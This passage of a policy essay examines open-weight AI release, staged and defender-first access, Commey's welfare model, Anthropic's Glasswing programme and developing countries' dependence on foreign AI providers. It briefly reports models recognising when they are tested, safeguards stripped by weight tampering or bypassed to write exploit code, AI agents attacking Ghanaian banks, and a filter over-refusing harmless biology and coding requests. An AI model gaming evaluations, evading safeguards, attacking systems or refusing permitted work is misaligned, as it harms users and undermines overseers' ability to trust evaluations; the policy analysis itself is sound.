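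OpenAI and Google later signed the industry letter, leaving Anthropic as the most prominent company that had not, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He opposes banning American businesses from using them, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses and the ban would mostly protect American AI companies from competition. He wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and supports proposals to exempt weaker ones.

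A test with that exemption would not directly burden Sunbird AI, which answers part of the charge. But it would still burden open developers more than closed ones. If a model turns out to be good at designing pathogens, a closed developer can add monitoring and perhaps release it anyway. An open developer cannot add monitoring, so it must weaken the model or withhold it. This difference follows from how the two kinds of release work, but closed companies still benefit from it. Governments could limit that advantage by exempting everything well below the frontier and making sure that no competitor runs the tests.

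### Options between open and closed

Developers could publish only their smaller models, much as Google publishes Gemma and keeps Gemini on its own servers. This would preserve most of today's downloads. It would not meet the needs of people who require reliable agents or hard medical reasoning, or of people who speak languages with little training data, where weaker models lag furthest behind stronger ones. Small models also keep improving, so a size that is safe to publish this year may not be safe in three years.

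Staged release gives defenders a head start. Z.ai let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 first, then widened access and opened the API, and published the weights last. This helps organisations that are among the partners or that install software updates promptly, but many district hospitals don't. There is no quick patch against a virus, so a few weeks' delay helps very little in biology. Another option is to let only approved users download the weights, but a single leak would make the model public.

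Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Tse and colleagues rate this among the most durable defences available, and cite studies in which filtered models were far harder to tamper with than models patched afterwards and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But they note that a user can give the model the missing information in a document, and that researchers don't yet know which training texts produce which abilities. Filtering would probably also deprive an Ebola researcher of some of the help it denies a bioterrorist, since both need knowledge of viruses. Anthropic and the research company AE Studio have worked on an alternative, which trains selected abilities into separate modules that a developer can leave out of the published version. So far researchers have shown this only at small scale.

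In a release review, an outside body tests the model before anyone can download it. The testers have to question the model and also try to remove its safeguards by modifying the weights, because ordinary questions show only how it behaves with them on. Frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes the results less reliable. Jurisdiction is the larger weakness, because an American review would not bind Moonshot, and Amodei concedes that effective testing would need China's participation.

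### The six stages of the November 2026 framework

Tse and colleagues combine these options into one procedure. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote their framework with Z.ai, which publishes the weights of its own leading models. So at least one company that could lose from limits on open release accepts some of them. The framework covers only open-weight models near the frontier, so it does not apply to models like Sunflower.

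It begins with risk identification, in which developers list the ways people could misuse the model and the accidents that could happen. Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release. The accidents matter most to small developers. Further training can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards, for example when a team trains a model in Luganda. Flaws in a popular base model also spread to everything built on it. The provider of a hosted model can fix a flaw for all its customers, but the owners of those 151,448 Qwen derivatives would each have to install the fix.

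Developers then set risk thresholds. They consider where people will run the model, who might cause harm with it, what it can do once a well-resourced team has tampered with it, and how much harm society can absorb. Risk is too high when the first three together could cause more harm than society can absorb. Because an open model reaches every kind of user at once, its threshold should be lower than a closed model's.

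The fourth consideration is awkward for developing countries because a model could be acceptable in a country with well-defended hospitals and unacceptable in one without them, but a published file reaches both on the same day. The framework does not specify which country's resilience should count. Using the best-protected countries as the standard would expose the others to a risk that nobody assessed for them, while using the least-protected would delay release for everyone, including clinics that wanted the model.

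The third stage, risk analysis, continues throughout the model's life. Before release, developers should simulate tampering and compare the model with tools already available. Models that exceed the closed frontier need the most testing, including an outside audit, and models well below it need much less. This is sensible on the whole, but a model four months behind a fast-moving frontier can still be very dangerous. To identify such models, developers have to rely on fixed "red lines" for each type of harm, which the framework takes from a companion document.

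Risk evaluation sorts models into zones:

| Zone | Judgement | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Acceptable, even after malicious modification | Publishes the weights, with documentation |
| Yellow | Tolerable with precautions | Releases in stages, limits downloads to approved users, or offers an API while it evaluates publishing the weights |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends release until it has evaluated the model again |

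After publication, a developer that moves a model to the red zone can no longer suspend anything.

In the risk mitigation stage, the framework puts most of the effort before release, starting with filtering the training data. Later safeguards are fragile. Attackers have broken leading "unlearning" methods, which try to make a trained model forget something, by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. The last stage, risk governance, assigns duties to developers, to those who adapt models and to hosting sites. It is unresolved who is responsible when someone modifies a model and does harm with it.

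Companies can use this procedure today, but no government enforces it. The thresholds depend on an overall judgement that can't be checked against a score, and the developer who makes that judgement usually wants to publish the model. An outside reviewer for yellow-zone models would make the framework more credible than further detail would.

### What a ban would cost

A government cannot delete files from computers all over the world, so any ban has to work on companies within its reach. In September 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly considering several such measures against Chinese developers (Sharma). One was the Entity List, which restricts trade with foreign organisations that the United States considers a security risk. Another was an order making American companies liable if they host Chinese models. A direct ban on downloads may not be lawful in the United States, partly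 because it is unclear whether weights count as protected speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) examines this question. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Beijing has also considered export controls on open weights. Yet in July, 21 Pacific Rim economies, including the United States, signed a statement in Chengdu that endorsed open-source AI with strong security assurance (theCUBE Research).

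| Measure | How it would work | Likely effect on a developer in Kampala |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on use by American businesses | Penalties for firms that use Chinese models | Little direct effect |
| Liability for American hosts | Hugging Face and American cloud companies drop Chinese models | Loses the main download site and perhaps the rented servers, and may turn to Chinese sites |
| Chinese export controls on the newest weights | Chinese companies keep their best models at home | Keeps existing copies but gets no successor |
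| Ban on American open weights only | American companies stop publishing | Loses new versions of Gemma and depends more on China |
| Joint ban on weights near the frontier | Both governments require companies to keep such models closed | Keeps small models, which may improve more slowly |

Liability for hosts could do the most immediate damage because, as Sharma notes, African projects that aim for AI sovereignty rely heavily on American clouds. It would also do little to stop an attacker who runs a private copy on private servers. A ban on American weights alone would probably add the least safety relative to the harm it causes. Just Security argues that such a ban likely could not slow Chinese open models, and African developers would have fewer competing suppliers to bargain with.

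Some users would lose more than others. A clinic with internet access could move to a hosted model and might get better answers, judging by the Rwandan test. The Kenyan entrepreneur already has a working copy, but the next entrepreneur would pay perhaps 40 times as much, if the estimate of $1 million is right. Offline schools, dissidents and speakers of languages that large companies ignore would have no good substitute.

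Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes that the United States make safer open-weight models a national priority. That would give developers in Kampala another supplier, which they might trust more. It would not stop an attacker from choosing the least safe model available, so it would do more for access than for safety. A joint limit on the few most dangerous releases, with small models exempt, would address more of the risk and do less harm to poor countries, but it requires an agreement between Washington and Beijing, which neither has yet offered.

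## Who is delayed when a powerful model is withheld

Limits on release mostly delay access to a model, and the value of that delay depends on who has to wait. A foreign intelligence service that can steal a model or build its own might have something equally good in a few months, while a rural bank might wait for years. In that case, withholding a model causes a longer delay for the people who need protection than for the people the developer wants to stop.

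*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) turns this worry into a calculation of social welfare. The mathematics is simple and helps separate several claims that people in this debate often treat as one.

### Four release policies and three groups

Commey imagines a laboratory that already has a dual-use model, one that helps with both attack and defence, and chooses one of four policies for it. "Defensive reach" in the table is Commey's assumption about the share of defenders each policy serves, with open release set at 1.

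| Policy | What the laboratory does | Defensive reach |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Keeps the model hosted or gated | 0.18 |
| Defender-first window | Gives the model to selected defenders now and publishes the weights after a set period | 0.48 |
| Safeguarded open weights | Publishes the weights now, with safeguards switched on | 1.00 |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Publishes the weights now, with hardly any safeguards | 1.00 |

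Three groups use the models that laboratories release. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, have the means to look for a substitute if a laboratory withholds its model, and can strip the safeguards from an open model. Opportunistic attackers have few resources and act mainly when a tool is cheap and easy to get. Distributed defenders are the many organisations and volunteer programmers who protect their own systems or maintain software that others use.

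### How long each group waits

Commey assumes that, under controlled access, the time adversaries and defenders each take to find an adequate substitute follows an exponential distribution, so a group's chance of finding one in the next month is the same however long it has already been looking. Each group has a yearly rate λ, and its average wait is 1/λ years. Commey sets λ at 0.95 for adversaries, an average wait of about 1.05 years, and at 0.70 for defenders, about 1.43 years.

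The rates of separate routes add up, so an adversary with a rate of 0.50 for stealing the weights and 0.45 for a comparable foreign release would have a total rate of 0.95. Adversaries will have a higher rate than defenders if they gain more from the capability or are better at getting around restrictions.

Proposition 1 concerns the time each group spends with the capability while the laboratory withholds its model. Commey counts later time for less, at a discount rate ρ of 0.35 a year, so a year from now counts for about 70% of today. The expected discounted time with a substitute is:

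Access = λ / (ρ × (λ + ρ))

This gives 2.09 years for adversaries and 1.90 for defenders, out of a maximum of 2.86 for a group that had the model from the start. Withholding therefore gives adversaries a lead of about two months of discounted time. The formula's value rises with λ, so adversaries have a lead exactly when their rate is higher than the defenders'.

Proposition 2 asks what release adds by a given date. By time t, a group already has a substitute with probability 1 − e^(−λt), and release helps only in the remaining cases. If q is how useful the model is to the group, then:

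Capability added by release = q × e^(−λt)

With q set to 1 for everyone, Commey's rates give these results:

| Time after the decision | Added for sophisticated adversaries | Added for defenders | Added for opportunistic attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.62 | 0.70 | Nearly 1 |
| 1 year | 0.39 | 0.50 | Nearly 1 |
| 2 years | 0.15 | 0.25 | Nearly 1 |

Supporters of open weights can cite the two middle columns, where defenders always gain more from release than the adversaries whom withholding is supposed to stop. But opportunistic attackers have almost no other way to get such a model, so nearly all their access would come from its release.

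### Why release need not win

Commey chose the rates of 0.95 and 0.70 as illustrations. Nobody has measured them, and other choices can reverse the result. If adversaries had a rate of 0.2 and defenders 1.5, release would add 0.82 to adversaries and 0.22 to defenders after a year.

In the full calculation, Commey also accounts for how useful the model is to each side, assuming a value of 1.10 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders. After a year, defenders still gain slightly more from release (0.47 against 0.43), but adversaries gain more throughout the first seven months.

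Release can do more harm than good even when defenders gain the most per head. Suppose a unit of capability did as much harm in any attacker's hands as it did good in a defender's. With the one-year figures from the table, release would add 0.50 of good and about 1.39 of harm. To break even, each unit would have to do about 2.8 times as much good in a defender's hands as harm in an attacker's. Opportunistic attackers may be much less effective, though. If they did only a tenth as much harm per unit, the total harm would be 0.49, almost equal to the good. Commey also counts a one-time loss for weights that nobody can recall, which would tip this near tie against release.

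Proposition 3 compares open release with controlled access as adversaries get faster, assuming that harm rises in proportion to capability. If adversaries could never find a substitute, withholding would stop them permanently. Let θ be the net loss from release in that situation, as a share of all the harm that sophisticated adversaries would do with the model. Release becomes the better policy when the adversaries' rate exceeds a threshold:

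Threshold rate = ρ × θ / (1 − θ)

If θ is 0.6, the threshold is 0.53, an average wait of about 1.9 years. Commey's adversaries are faster than that, so release is better. If θ is 0.8, the threshold is 1.4, an average wait of under nine months. Commey's adversaries are slower than that, so control is better. If θ is 1 or more, there is no threshold, because casual misuse or irreversible harm is so large that control is better however fast the adversaries are. If θ is zero or less, there is also no threshold, because release is always better.

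Proposition 4 adds the benefit defenders get from each other's work. A maintainer in Dakar may check code, or read bug reports in a language, that a security team in California would never look at. The more productive such participation is, the stronger the case for release, provided that:

(1 − friction) × reach under release > λ / (λ + ρ) × reach under control

Here λ is the defenders' rate, and Commey sets friction, the share of defensive work that safeguards obstruct, at 0.13. The left side is then 0.87 and the right side 0.12, so the condition holds by a wide margin. Meeting it does not show whether extra users produce extra protection, which is harder to establish.

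Commey then compared all four policies using a harm function in which large gaps between attackers and defenders do disproportionate damage. The table shows the results for the baseline assumptions and for 2,048 other combinations of 13 inputs. Welfare has no natural unit, and numbers closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Welfare at baseline | Share of combinations in which it came first |
|---|---|---|
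| Defender-first window of 1.72 years | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The window lengths in the last column vary because Commey chose the best one for each combination. The shares depend on the ranges Commey picked for the inputs, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access came first in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones. It came first in 2.5% of the combinations with the least casual misuse and in 38.2% of those with the most. The gap between safeguarded and minimally restricted weights shows that removable safeguards can still be worth having. Commey assumes they deter 62% of casual misuse, even though they do nothing against a sophisticated adversary.

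I read the result as a guide to which facts matter, and it gives no general verdict on open weights.

 The closest contest at the baseline is between two policies that both end with published weights.

### When a head start protects anyone

Selected defenders get the model on the first day of a window, but they are protected only once they have used it to find flaws, written repairs and installed them. Proposition 5 gives the chance that they finish before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If μ is the defenders' yearly rate of finishing, λ the adversaries' rate and τ the length of the window in years, then:

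Chance of a real head start = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ) × τ))

Commey sets μ at 2.5, so deployment takes about five months on average. A six-month window then succeeds 60% of the time and a one-year window 70%. Extending the window beyond about a year adds almost nothing to the head start. Even a window that never closed would succeed only 72% of the time, because adversaries sometimes catch up before deployment is complete.

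The speed of deployment matters far more than the length of the window. If deployment takes two years on average (μ = 0.5), a one-year window succeeds 26% of the time. That falls to 11% if adversaries are fast, with a rate of 4. Commey therefore recommends tying a window to milestones, such as tested patches and the number of systems they protect, and giving extra help to organisations that could not otherwise install the patches.

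### A small bank and a ministry

Commey treats all defenders as one population, so applying the calculation to a small bank in a developing country extends the paper. The numbers for the bank are invented.

If the bank's rate of finding a substitute is 0.3 a year, an average wait of more than three years, release would add 0.74 to the bank's capability after one year and 0.39 to a sophisticated adversary's. These figures assume that the bank can use the model as well as the adversary can. The bank's larger gain, which would favor open weights, holds only if the model is at least 52% as useful to the bank as to the adversary. A bank without a security engineer is unlikely to reach that level. If the model were a tenth as useful to the bank, the bank would gain 0.07.

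The bank also needs computers. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3. If the bank took 18 months to buy or rent such machines and hire someone to run them, it would still have gained nothing from the release a year later. In the meantime, opportunistic attackers could use the model through any cheap host.

Small banks often buy their software, so a head start for the supplier may help them more than a model of their own. The supplier has to repair the flaw, and then the bank has to install the repair. If both steps have exponential waiting times, the chance that both finish before adversaries find a substitute is the product of two fractions like the one at the start of Commey's formula. Suppose the supplier works at Commey's rate of 2.5 and the window has no fixed end:

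| Average time the bank takes to install the repair | Chance that it is protected in time |
|---|---|
| None | 72% |
| One month | 67% |
| Six months | 49% |
| Two years | 25% |

When a supplier has early access to a model, a bank that installs the supplier's updates within a month gets most of the protection without having access itself, but a bank that takes two years gets little.

A ministry's national incident response team may have skilled staff but no lawful way to get the newest model, so withholding the model harms it much more than it harms the small bank. This is a strong reason to include such teams in a defender-first window, which can be done without publishing the weights.

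### What the calculation leaves out

The most important omission is events that give adversaries and defenders a substitute at the same time, since Commey assumes that each group finds substitutes independently of the other. When a Chinese company publishes a strong open-weight model, for example, both groups can download it that day. The difference in how fast they find substitutes then matters less than who can use the model.

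Commey also treats access as all or nothing, although a substitute may be good at finding flaws and poor at repairing them. Commey assumes that selected defenders never leak the model and that their patches always work. In the baseline, open weights are useful as soon as they are published, though Commey also tests delays. With those delays, immediate safeguarded release does better than the defender-first window only if defenders start using the weights sooner than sophisticated adversaries do, which few clinics or small banks could manage.

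The welfare total adds up everyone's gains and losses, so a policy can score well even if small banks in poor countries lose. The risk that a provider cuts off a customer is counted only as part of a general cost, which the baseline sets to zero.

Most of the missing evidence is about time. The UK testers' lag of 4 to 7 months does not measure how long a criminal group takes to get a usable substitute, or how long a hospital takes to deploy a patch.

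### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

Project Glasswing is the largest real test of a defender-first window so far. It differs from Commey's version in that Anthropic has never said it will publish the weights. None of the eleven outside companies and organisations that Anthropic named at the launch in April 2026 is based in a developing country. They include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and one bank, JPMorganChase.

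The June expansion added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and health care. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many supply software that other organisations and governments rely on.

Anthropic did not publish the list of countries, but the Financial Times did. Business Today (2026) repeats 14 of the names: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* adds the United Kingdom and notes that the list came from one person familiar with the matter. India is the only developing country among these 15. Anthropic spoke of more than 15 countries,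 so at least one is missing, and it could be another developing country.

According to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), fewer than ten Indian public and private bodies received access to the model, and neither they nor Anthropic disclosed their names. In the preceding weeks, the Indian technology ministry and Nasscom, the software industry's association, had held meetings to ask for access. Few other developing countries have an industry that could lobby for access as effectively.

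The 100-million criterion favours large countries and global suppliers. Ghana has about 35 million people, so even an attack that stopped every bank in the country would affect too few people to meet it. The criterion is defensible if the aim is to protect the most people per partner, and a fix to Linux or a web browser also protects users in Ghana. But it leaves out vital software that only one small country depends on, such as a national payment system or a locally written tax database.

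### Finding flaws and fixing them

By late May, Anthropic could report how quickly the findings led to protection, the speed that Proposition 5 depends on. Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 as real, but only 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated.

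Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to software maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14%. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Anthropic expected many more patches because the usual 90-day period before it publishes a flaw had barely begun. It had probably also missed some patches released without a public notice.

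Companies that repair their own code were faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Customers of a separate Anthropic product, which ran on a weaker public model, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that poorer organisations use for free, so the slower figure is probably more relevant to them.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, matched Mythos 5 on the UK testers' simulated networks about six and a half months after Glasswing began. At Commey's deployment rate of 2.5, an organisation that joined in April had a 75% chance of being protected by then. At a rate of 0.5, the chance was 24%. These percentages depend on the assumed deployment speed, but they suggest that six and a half months was long enough for a company like Mozilla and too short for an organisation that takes years to replace its systems.

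### How access widened after June

Fable 5, Anthropic's public version of the model, only partly ended the window. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) explains that Fable 5 blocks some high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. An ordinary bank could therefore use Fable 5 for its paperwork, but not for the full range of work that Glasswing partners were doing. A US government order in June also interrupted access to the newest models, and Anthropic was able to restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations before its foreign partners.

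In August Anthropic began to offer customers results from Claude Mythos 5 without direct access to the model. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), it argues that most of the danger comes from direct access, because a malicious user can steer the model towards an attack, while a user who receives only a suggested patch or a security alert can do much less harm. Customers on its enterprise plan could scan their own code with Mythos 5, and security companies could build it into their products. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that secure open-source software.

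This approach suits the small bank, which would need only a supplier that uses such a product, not its own chips or a place among 200 partners. The bank would still have to pay the supplier and install the patches.

On 6 October Anthropic replaced its separate arrangements with three tiers of access for security professionals, and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that anyone on a paid plan can apply, including individuals, but free users cannot. By November the newest version, Mythos 5.2, cost $8 per million input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads), down from $25 for Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* also describes a parallel programme for life scientists, which might let a Ugandan virologist avoid the refusals that verified researchers usually meet.

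A central bank in a poor country can now apply for access, but it has to pass Anthropic's checks, pay in dollars, and by default let Anthropic keep its data for 30 days for safety monitoring. It may hesitate to send the source code of its payment system to a foreign company on those terms.

Governments in the United States get more help. StateScoop reports that Anthropic offers state, local, tribal and territorial governments up to $15 million in credits, with up to $100,000 for each smaller government. A similar scheme for finance ministries and central banks in low-income countries would cost little compared with the $100 million in credits for Glasswing.

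Shortly after Mythos Preview, OpenAI also gave its hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, a limited release. It granted access to the European Commission and offered what it calls "trusted access" to cybersecurity defenders whose identity it had verified, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). Verifying individuals opens access to more people than inviting selected companies does. A security engineer in Lagos could qualify in principle, though someone without a well-known employer may find it harder to prove who they are.

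### The case against a narrow start, and the case for it

Chatham House, a British think tank, objects that these programmes left out most of the world. Most governments, central banks and organisations could come to depend on American firms for their cybersecurity, and regulators can't prepare for new capabilities they can't examine. It proposes that countries outside the United States and China share information and negotiate as a bloc, starting from an existing network on AI risk that includes Kenya. A bloc would have more to offer an AI company than Kenya would alone, but the company could still refuse.

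Axios reports that AI companies now help decide which security firms have the best tools. Commey's paper argues that a laboratory may prefer more restriction than is good for society, because it earns money from controlled access whether or not the delay protects anyone. A company may also restrict too little, when it gives weights away to win a market and other people are harmed by misuse. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over work of this kind, which would remove some of the conflict of interest.

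Anthropic's main reason for starting narrowly was that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model. It also expected rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so it wanted to begin with the software that the most people depend on. It acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need such tools eventually. Its April announcement also gave a reason less related to safety, arguing that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. That may partly explain why the reported list consists almost entirely of American allies.

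The safety argument justifies keeping the model from the general public, but it is a weaker reason for leaving out central banks and national response teams, which are few and easy to identify. Some of them might have failed the security requirements, and a stolen login to Mythos Preview would have been valuable to an attacker. Anthropic could have offered those institutions scans and patches from the start, as it did for other customers in August.

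Small financial institutions are the clearest case of unmet need. FinDev Gateway's *FinDev Guide to Mythos* found it unclear whether Glasswing's protection would reach the microfinance lenders, community banks and mobile money operators that serve poor customers. It cites a July 2024 ransomware attack on one technology provider in India that disrupted payments at nearly 300 small banks. The attack also supports Anthropic's emphasis on suppliers, since securing that provider would have protected all of the banks.

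Ogden (2026), in *(Don't Let Them Be) Too Small To Save*, judges that there is practically no response to AI-enabled attacks in low- and middle-income countries. Nearly four in five adults now have a formal financial account, and lenders reached many of them by moving from cash to digital systems. Small lenders hold accounts at larger banks, so a break-in at one can give attackers a path to others. Attacks have also become so cheap that even a rural lender is worth attacking.

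On 27 November 2026, banking apps and USSD services, the text menus that work on basic phones, failed for many customers in Ghana. The Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, in *Bank of Ghana imposes transaction limits after cyber attacks* (2026), names GCB Bank, Fidelity Bank and Stanbic Bank among those affected. Two days later the central bank limited mobile money and bank transactions and said that deposits were safe. It attributed the disruption to groups of AI agents that divide up an intrusion and share what they learn, according to GhanaWeb's *BoG uncovers 'sophisticated' cyber-attack behind banking disruptions* (2026). Some institutions counted over 200,000 attempts to enter their systems in about a day, according to The New Statesman's *Bank of Ghana prioritizes containing AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026).

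Early access to Mythos Preview might not have prevented this. GhanaWeb explains that such agents can use valid passwords and ordinary administrative tools, and repairing software flaws does little against a stolen password. But a strong model can also watch for suspicious behaviour. At one of the Glasswing banks, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone took over a customer's email account.

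Commey suggests that national response teams and operators of critical infrastructure prepare for a hosted model refusing to examine live attack code, as happened to Hugging Face in July. They could test an open-weight model in advance and keep it on their own machines, or agree on an emergency procedure with a provider that has already verified them. A central bank could make either arrangement for its small banks, most of which could not do so alone.

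## Dependence on models controlled abroad

A central bank that agrees an emergency procedure with a foreign AI company relies on the company to honour it and on the company's government to allow it. Every public service built on a hosted model has this weakness. The provider can withdraw the model, raise its price, change its behaviour or retire it, and it can see the data the service sends. The provider's government can also intervene, as the United States did in June 2026.

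### What a provider could do to a public service

Withdrawing a model does the most damage where staff can no longer do the work themselves. AI Consult comments on notes that a clinical officer has already written, so Penda's officers would go on treating patients if it were withdrawn. On the trial's best estimate, they would have about five more treatment failures per 1,000 patients, and possibly no more than they have now. A benefits office that had handed its claims to an AI agent and dismissed its clerks would stop paying people if it lost the agent. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) describes a hypothetical Latin American country that runs its power grid, ports or soy supply chain on a foreign company's AI platform. Sanctions or a corporate dispute could disrupt its food exports.

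A price rise is slower and easier to plan for. GPT-4o costs Penda about four cents per patient. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) lists the largest model in a new family at five times the price per token of the smallest. A fivefold rise would take Penda's fee to 20 cents per patient, or about $80,000 a year, which is more than the 15 cents per patient Penda saved on antibiotics. But the price of any given level of ability has been falling, so a provider that raised its fee this much would probably lose the customer.

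Changes in a model's behaviour are harder to notice. When Anthropic brought back Fable 5 in July, it admitted that its new filter would divert more harmless coding requests to an older model. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users also complained that the model now refused basic biology questions. Anthropic notifies users when the filter blocks a request, but a clinic's software might not show that notice to the nurse, who would then unknowingly get answers from a model that nobody had tested for the job.

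Providers usually give notice before they retire a model, so a service has time to switch to another, but it has to repeat its tests. Penda's trial tested a tool that used GPT-4o. A ministry that adopted the tool because of that trial would have to decide whether the result also holds for a successor model, and a second trial would take longer than many models stay current.

Providers' access to data harms patients rather than the service, and changing provider does not undo the harm. Anthropic's 30-day retention of customers' data also applies to Fable 5. Vota (2026) writes in *Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa's Artificial Intelligence Floor* that a US law lets American authorities demand data from American companies wherever the servers are. They can therefore demand patient notes stored on a server in Nairobi if an American company runs it. In Nigeria, BusinessDay quotes a warning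 that such questions "belong in cabinet meetings" and not only in technology departments.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected Glasswing partners. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including those inside the United States and its own foreign staff. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it told customers that all its other models would keep working, so a clinic using Claude Opus 4.8 would not have lost access.

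Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, describes this as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The firm warns that some software switches automatically to the newest model, so an organisation could have depended on Fable 5 without choosing it. A public service can prevent such a switch by fixing the model version in its software.

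The order was a security measure. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit the flaw. The government feared that hostile users could do the same. Anthropic then gave the task to other models. Several weaker ones, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the demonstration code. If these results are right, this particular bypass added almost no risk, and the order prevented very little. But the company had an obvious interest in that result, and in June nobody could rule out that a wider bypass existed. Anthropic agrees that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

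Relations between the two sides were already bad. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use the models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. A health ministry abroad can't easily tell whether a cut-off reflects a real danger or a dispute in Washington, and its clinics lose access either way.

Americans got access back first. On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).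 The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if the company breaks these promises or circumstances change.

OpenAI faced a milder restriction. On 26 June it announced three GPT-5.6 models but, at the government's request, gave them only to about 20 partners. It released them to the public on 9 July, after the administration approved (Quartz, 2026). The restriction covered the flagship and also Luna, the cheapest of the three and the kind of model a clinic would be likely to buy. OpenAI complied but objected to such a process becoming the default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from users and from partners abroad. A delayed release is much less harmful than a recall because nobody loses a tool already in use.

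A recall as short as June's does little harm to a service with a fallback. In the invented country used earlier, AI prevents 5 errors per 1,000 visits and clinics handle 10 million visits a year. Nineteen days without AI would lead to about 2,600 errors that the tool would have prevented. If the clinics could switch immediately to an older model that prevented 90% as many errors, the figure would be about 260.

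### Reactions in India and Africa

India had the most to lose, because it is Anthropic's second-largest market. One day before the order, Tata Consultancy Services had announced a plan to train 50,000 staff on Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* collects the responses. Mohandas Pai, a technology investor, called for an annual fund of 500 billion rupees (roughly $5 billion), nearly five times the total budget the government approved for its IndiaAI Mission in 2024. Sridhar Vembu, who founded the software company Zoho, wanted India to use smaller and open models, including Chinese ones. Others did not think India needs its own frontier models. Outlook Business lists Nandan Nilekani and N. Chandrasekaran, two of the country's best-known business leaders, among those who would rather build applications.

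The Indian technology ministry was still seeking access to Mythos 5 in early July. Its top official, S. Krishnan, said that the ministry had meanwhile begun testing critical government software with other models that were "around 60-70% as capable as Mythos", according to Gupta (2026), in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*. That is a rough estimate from a speech. If it means that the substitutes find about two thirds of the flaws, an attacker with a better model could find some of the rest. But the ministry's testing shows that a government with skilled staff can do a good part of the work within weeks of losing its first choice of model.

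African governments learned of the order from the news. Vota writes that African ministries, start-ups and clinics were beginning to build on the service that Washington switched off, though that seems unlikely for Fable 5 itself, which had been public for three days. Yasmine Abdillahi of the Atlantic Council thinks few institutions anywhere had come to depend on it, and worries more about the next time. Abdillahi cites the precedent of the 1990s, when the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and American companies sold weakened security products abroad. Open-source alternatives, European pressure and commercial demand eventually ended those controls, and African countries benefited without having had any say. If the June order became a standing system, American companies might again offer a full version at home and a weaker one elsewhere.

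Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, describes similar alarm in Europe, where some had already been calling this power a "kill switch". The reaction was much stronger than the practical damage alone would explain, partly because the order came without warning and offered no appeal. A government planning a ten-year health record system has good reason to care about such an order even if it never wanted Fable 5.

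### Carnegie's four scenarios

How much losing access to a foreign model matters depends on what else is available. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, sets out four scenarios based on the speed of progress at the frontier and the frontier premium. It addresses middle powers, countries such as India and France that have some international influence but trail the United States and China in AI.

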